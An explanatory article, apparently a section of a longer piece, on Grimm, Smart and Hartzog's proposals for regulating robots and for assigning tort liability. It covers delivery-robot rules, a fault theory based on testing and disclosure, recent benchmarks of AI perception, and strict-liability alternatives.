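At the same 2021 conference, Hartzog led a workshop in which participants examined a draft law for an imaginary city. The draft included a similar rule, which required delivery robots to give priority to people's mobility and move away from assistive devices such as wheelchairs. It also banned facial recognition and limited data collection to what the robot needed for its work. Grimm and Thomasen's questions apply to the wheelchair rule roughly as follows.

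The robot has to recognize a wheelchair. A laser near the ground can detect an obstacle, but it gives little basis for telling a wheelchair from a shopping cart, so the robot needs cameras and software trained on pictures of wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Starship's delivery robots already carried ten cameras, eight ultrasonic sensors, GPS and radar, but one had driven into a canal the year before. At the workshop, Grimm also raised the privacy concern that making a robot more aware of the people around it means collecting more data about them. Here, the software would be sorting passers-by according to whether they seem disabled.

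The software will also make mistakes, and its designer has to choose which kind. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 people a day, ten of whom use an assistive device. The error rates here are invented:

| Setting | Share of devices missed | Share of other people mistaken for device users | Devices missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 5% | One every ten days | About 50 a day |
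| Bold | 10% | 0.1% | One a day | About one a day |

The bold setting breaks the rule every day. The cautious one breaks it less often but leaves a robot standing on the sidewalk about 50 times a day, where it may block a wheelchair. Grimm and Thomasen also ask how anyone could be sure that a violation came from faulty technology and not a deliberate choice by the designer. In this example it comes from both, because the camera makes the error and the company chose how often to tolerate it.

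Lawyers could respond by changing the rule so that the robot has to give way to everyone. It would then no longer need to recognize wheelchairs, and simpler sensors that affect privacy less may be enough, although black jeans would still be a problem. The robot would also be slower, perhaps too slow to be worth running on a busy street.

Engineers could instead simplify the robot's surroundings. Grimm calls this building a "tunnel" for the robot, an idea she drew from orchards, where a picking robot's success depends on growers pruning the trees to suit it. On a sidewalk, the equivalent might be a marked lane. Unlike pruning an orchard, though, marking a lane for robots takes space from pedestrians, which conflicts with Thomasen's principle.

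If neither change works, a remote worker could take over whenever the software's confidence is low. This would deal with the gap by giving up some autonomy, but it would also let a stranger watch through the cameras, which worried people in the telepresence experiment.

In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) start from the rules cities already have. They would have officials ask what kind of space a robot occupies, what kinds of interaction it creates and what infrastructure it depends on. For the wheelchair problem, these questions lead to disability law and to the permits cities require for food carts and sidewalk cafés, so a city could act immediately. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, and some of them reported robots blocking wheelchairs and strollers.

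But Moe and Andrews acknowledge that existing law has no rule for how a robot should yield to pedestrians and signal that it is yielding. Grimm and Thomasen's method is more useful there, because it involves writing the missing rule and checking whether a machine can follow it. A city could reasonably apply existing rules first and use the slower method only where those rules have gaps.

A cautious stop that is harmless for one robot can block a city when a whole fleet does it at once. Moe and Andrews also describe such a case. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the law required, and asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and the cars stopped in the road. Waymo counted nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 cars by hand.

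Neither approach settles whether a city should allow the robots at all. Hartzog asked the workshop whether "the juice is worth the squeeze", and Toronto has banned delivery robots from its sidewalks. Grimm and Thomasen look for rules that leave a viable product, which makes most sense once a city has decided it wants the robots.

### Talks and advice on liability

In November 2021, two months after the sidewalk paper, Grimm and Thomasen joined a committee advising the British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body in Canada. The institute says in its consultation paper that the committee was there to help it develop reforms to the common law of torts, which deals with compensation for harm. The committee contributed to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), which recommends how tort law should deal with autonomous systems. In *Robotics Seminar 12/8*, an announcement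 of a talk by Grimm, Smart describes this work more broadly, as guidance for the Canadian government on regulating AI and robots.

Grimm devised a lunchtime game, Law-botics, for the workshop before We Robot in 2023. Players tried to launch a robot delivery company that met a community's needs, according to Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023). She spoke to the Oregon State Bar late that year, and says in *AI and Civil Liability* that the talk drew partly on the British Columbia work.

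According to the summary of her Oregon State seminar, *AI, Robots, and Civil Liability*, Grimm argued that the law should treat AI as "just another part of product development, with a few caveats". A system that can handle more varied conditions than a conventional machine is also harder to check in advance, and an injured person will have more trouble getting evidence of what went wrong.

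## Fault as a failure to test and inform

Grimm had worked on both difficulties, checking a system in advance and proving afterward what went wrong, since at least 2017. That year she, Smart and Hartzog presented a theory of fault at We Robot. A 2018 conference paper turned it into a method for engineers, and a 2021 article developed it into a full legal argument. The three argue that when an autonomous system hurts someone in a way nobody predicted, the law can still look for fault in how its makers tested it and what they told each other and its users.

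Tort law normally leaves a loss with the person who suffered it unless there is a good reason to make someone else pay. The usual reason is fault, or blameworthy conduct. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and courts judge it by comparing the risk with the burden of preventing it. Suppose a $50 sensor would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that a delivery robot causes a $100,000 injury. The expected harm is $100 per robot, which is more than the sensor costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. If the company fits the sensor and a robot still hurts someone, it has taken reasonable care and probably owes nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay whether or not it had taken reasonable care.

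### The argument

A company can't take precautions against a risk it had no reason to expect. Smart and colleagues give the example of a woman in South Korea who was asleep on the floor in 2015 when a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. Paramedics had to free her. The robot presumably did not register hair as an obstacle. She may have assumed it would avoid her, and its designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats.

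Robot software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but it is still hard to predict for two reasons. First, a neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody can be sure what a small change in its input will do without trying it. By contrast, an engineer can describe a thermostat's behavior with three parameters, and turning it up a little produces a little more heat. Second, a robot's categories differ from a person's. The software may treat a person in a red shirt and an apple each as a patch of red pixels of a certain size.

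Makers can get more control over a robot by restricting it to a narrow set of conditions, but then it is less useful elsewhere. Otherwise they can only give it examples of good behavior and hope that it generalizes, which Smart and colleagues compare to coaching. Makers do control how thoroughly they test the robot and how much they disclose about its limits, so the theory bases fault on testing and disclosure. A company can't excuse a failure as unexpected if it never looked for it.

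This argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictable behavior to unforeseeable harm. A carmaker can't predict which pedestrians its software will miss, but it can expect the software to miss some, and an ordinary negligence claim could rest on that. Smart and colleagues partly accept this, since they count "known unknowns" among the things makers must find and disclose. Negligence law may therefore work without their theory, but the theory is still useful for describing what carelessness looks like in robotics.

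### Who owes what to whom

The theory divides the people involved into three groups. Developers make the sensors and algorithms. Procurers, also called merchants, assemble these into a product for a particular job, and end-users operate it. Procurers deal with both developers and end-users, who do not deal directly with each other. One company can be both developer and procurer.

Smart and colleagues then name four kinds of failure and illustrate them with the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown. His Tesla was on Autopilot and, in their account, its sensors misidentified a truck as a cloud.

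| Failure | What goes wrong | Who owes what | Possible form in the Tesla crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The system misidentifies something | The developer tells the procurer how detection can fail | The truck registers as a cloud |
| Semantic | The software does not do what people meant | The procurer specifies what it wants, and the developer explains how the software will interpret that | The software does not capture the instruction to detect anything the car might hit |
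| Testing | A necessary test is missing or badly done | The developer runs the tests, and the procurer lists the conditions of use | Nobody tests white objects lit from behind |
| Warning | Users don't learn of a danger they could avoid | The developer informs the procurer, who informs the end-user | Nobody tells the driver that the sensors fail with the sun in certain positions |

The article uses "syntactic failure" both for the machine's mistake and for the developer's silence about it, but only the silence is blameworthy. Developers can skip a test if they can show that the likely harm is too small to justify the cost, the same comparison a court makes in any negligence case.

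A clear warning can shift fault to a user who ignores it, but only if people can realistically follow it. Some cars drive themselves but require the driver to take over in an emergency, which people do badly because they stop paying attention. Smart and colleagues cite a report that even Ford's engineers dozed off while monitoring its test cars. They say the procurer must then make the car safe whatever the driver does, or redesign it.

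Bystanders are not among the three parties. Nobody can give a pedestrian a manual, so her only protections under the theory are the duty to test and the rule that a product must be safe where warnings can't work.

### The patrol robot

*An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Smart and Hartzog, 2018) shows how the method would work for a hypothetical robot that patrols a factory at night and raises an alarm if it finds anyone without a security pass.

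The procurer first lists the nouns and verbs that the job requires, and the developer writes beside each one what the robot will measure or do. A "person" becomes a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera's view. "Equipment" is anything other than a wall that a laser scan detects at knee height. A "security pass" is a radio tag that the robot can read from ten feet away, and to "confront" someone is to move within three feet and ask for the pass.

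Writing this down exposes problems before anyone builds the robot. The developer knows that the laser can miss tall, thin objects and works badly in bright daylight. The procurer can change the factory, for instance by putting drapes on the tables and keeping the robot out of sunlit areas, or the developer can add a second laser that scans vertically.

Under the rules, the robot always looks for people, confronts anyone it detects, then checks their pass, and raises the alarm if the check fails. Suppose a guard with a valid pass walks in. The robot detects the guard, approaches, asks for the pass and accepts it. It then detects the guard again and repeats the request for as long as the guard stays in view. Every part has worked correctly, and tests of the camera and the tag reader would have found nothing wrong. This is a semantic failure, and Grimm and colleagues fix it by adding another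 verb, "track". Handling two people in the room at once would require a further change.

The procurer then states the assumptions, for example that an intruder may crouch or that the guard comes once an hour and turns on the lights. Finally, the procurer describes complete scenarios and defines success in each. In one, a single intruder enters, tries to steal something and leaves. The sample specification defines success as detecting 80 percent of such intruders.

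If the specification allows the robot to miss one intruder in five, one missed burglar proves little. After a burglary, the two sides would instead argue about whether the developer ran the test and whether the factory's owner knew the robot could miss that many. The size of the test would matter too, because a robot that catches 40 of 50 simulated intruders meets the target exactly, but its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent.

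### Whether test data can represent the world

The 2021 article suggests a way to collect realistic data for a similar robot. The robot follows a human guard for several nights and records its sensor data, and the guard presses a button whenever someone looks suspicious. But if all those nights were moonless Fridays with few people around, the robot may fail on a Monday with a full moon, which changes the colors in its images, or when several people arrive together.

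Smart and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully solve this problem. They ask how a developer can know that recorded data are representative, whether someone has to visit every place where a robot might work, and how to check that a simulator matches reality. Without good answers, they write, "we are really just kicking the can down the road." Grimm encountered the last problem in her grasping research, where simulated grasps often ended differently from real ones. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the risks of AI in physical machines, lists this gap between simulation and reality as a persistent source of accidents.

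The theory's premise that robots are unpredictable also limits how much testing can show. Steel is easy to certify because its behavior between two tested loads lies between the two results. Grimm and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed for autonomous systems, so a robot that passes tests in dim and bright light may still fail in medium light. Tests can therefore measure how often a robot fails under certain conditions, but they can't show that it will be safe on a particular occasion.

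Nobody can test everything, so a court would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. Foreseeability would still matter, but it would be easier to judge. Hardly anyone would have predicted the vacuum cleaner accident, but a company selling a floor-cleaning robot in South Korea could have been expected to test it around people lying on the floor.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that developers share their test sets and add each new failure to them, much as the standards for cribs and car seats have grown. A court could then ask whether a company had run the current set. This would work best for common components such as person detectors, and less well for robots with unusual jobs.

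### Machine perception since 2021

The theory's account of machine perception dates from 2017 to 2021. Smart and colleagues wrote that a robot could recognize things like shirts and apples as reliably as a person only if it had a person's background knowledge about them, and that encoding all of that knowledge was impossible. Large AI models now learn much of it from data, so engineers no longer have to encode it by hand.

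AI models are now accurate on simple questions but less consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent. Part of this drop is expected, because a system that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But a robot makes such judgments all day, so consistency matters more for liability than a single success. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The questions were ones that some model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rate on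 ordinary pictures is probably lower.

People are not always the better judges, either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 percent of questions about how objects are placed relative to one another, compared with 87.2 percent for people. On questions about whether objects are within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6 percent and people 71.3 percent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. Models still fall short on other tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models all failed on 16 percent of 2,876 visual items in each of three runs.

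*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) may contain the most relevant result for a court. It sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. If different companies' models share a weakness, a developer can learn about it from published tests and will find it harder to call the resulting accident unforeseeable. However, these benchmarks cover general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures, and many robots run smaller, faster software that may fail differently. Machines still fail in ways that surprise people, as the theory assumes, but its explanation of why is out of date.

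### Strict liability and machine logs

The main alternative to the theory is to stop looking for fault. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) proposes strict liability for a narrow group of accidents. He thinks existing product liability law can handle most crashes of driverless cars, even when engineers can't find the defect. For example, many drivers had complained that their Toyotas accelerated suddenly, and a jury could infer that the car was to blame although nobody had identified the cause.

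Vladeck is concerned with accidents that nobody can reasonably attribute to a car's design or manufacture. He imagines a car programmed to avoid hitting a person no matter what. A woman runs into the road, and the car brakes gently and hits her instead of braking hard or swerving into a wall. Its mechanical parts worked, and she would struggle to prove that a better design existed. Jurors might find the gentle braking sensible, since it protected the passengers. She would probably lose under current law, so Vladeck would make the car's creators pay regardless of fault.

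He argues that an innocent person shouldn't have to bear the loss, and that the creators can spread its cost through the price of their cars. Strict liability would also avoid expensive lawsuits over complex technology, and he expects a predictable rule to be better for innovation than an uncertain search for fault. He concedes that such accidents may never happen.

The education theory does not help this woman if everyone tested the car properly and disclosed its limits. It could also make lawsuits more expensive, because lawyers would have test sets and specifications to argue over. Smart and colleagues answer that they are offering an additional approach. They find strict liability compelling in some contexts and do not choose between the two, but they think courts, lawmakers and companies might more readily accept a fault-based rule with the right framework.

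The two approaches could work together. Vladeck notes that the parts of a driverless car most prone to undetectable failure may come from a company other than the carmaker. The law could make the carmaker compensate the victim immediately and then use the four failures to decide how much a sensor supplier owes the carmaker. Smart and colleagues suggest something similar, saying that their theory could help courts divide responsibility among several parties.

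Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that fault is easier to prove than either side assumes. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from an accident itself. In the English case that established the rule, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to show what had happened inside. Casey argues that, similarly, nobody has to find the faulty line of code in a robot's software, because the robot's sensors have recorded the events around the accident in detail and a court can infer fault from those events.

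Casey points to 86 accidents in California between 2014 and September 2018 that involved cars in autonomous mode. He says authorities assigned fault in every one and found the automated system responsible in only two. He acknowledges that none of these decisions formally applied the rule. Many of the accidents were also easy cases, such as a human driver running into the back of a stationary car, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works when the machine is to blame.

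Casey also argues that "strict" product liability is mostly negligence under another name, since a plaintiff who objects to a product's design or warnings usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better. If he is right, the education theory also matters in product cases. Applying it would take evidence beyond the car's logs, which can show that the car failed to brake for a pedestrian but not whether the developer had ever tested that situation or told the carmaker about the weakness. Under Casey's rule, the manufacturer could try to rebut the inference of fault, and its test records would be an obvious place to start.

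### Use of the theory

Hartzog has applied the four failures to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. News@Northeastern's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* lists questions lawyers might ask. Did the developers say that the sensors might miss a jaywalker? Did the carmaker explain how much autonomy it wanted? Did the companies test enough scenarios, and did the supervising driver know that she might have to brake? The driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and the car's software was not designed to brake hard when it could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and later charged the driver with negligent homicide.

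A civil court could have used the questions to examine more than the driver's phone. But Uber was developing the driving system itself, so there was less need to divide blame between developer and procurer, which is where the theory is most useful.

Apparently, no court or legislature has adopted the theory, and no scholar outside the group has applied it. Smart and colleagues called it a provocation and said it needed much more development, including research on which tests matter most and what counts as failing them. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require testing and certification for AI systems in physical machines and to clarify who is liable for them. Mandatory tests would give courts a minimum standard, though a company could pass them all and still leave out a test its product needed.
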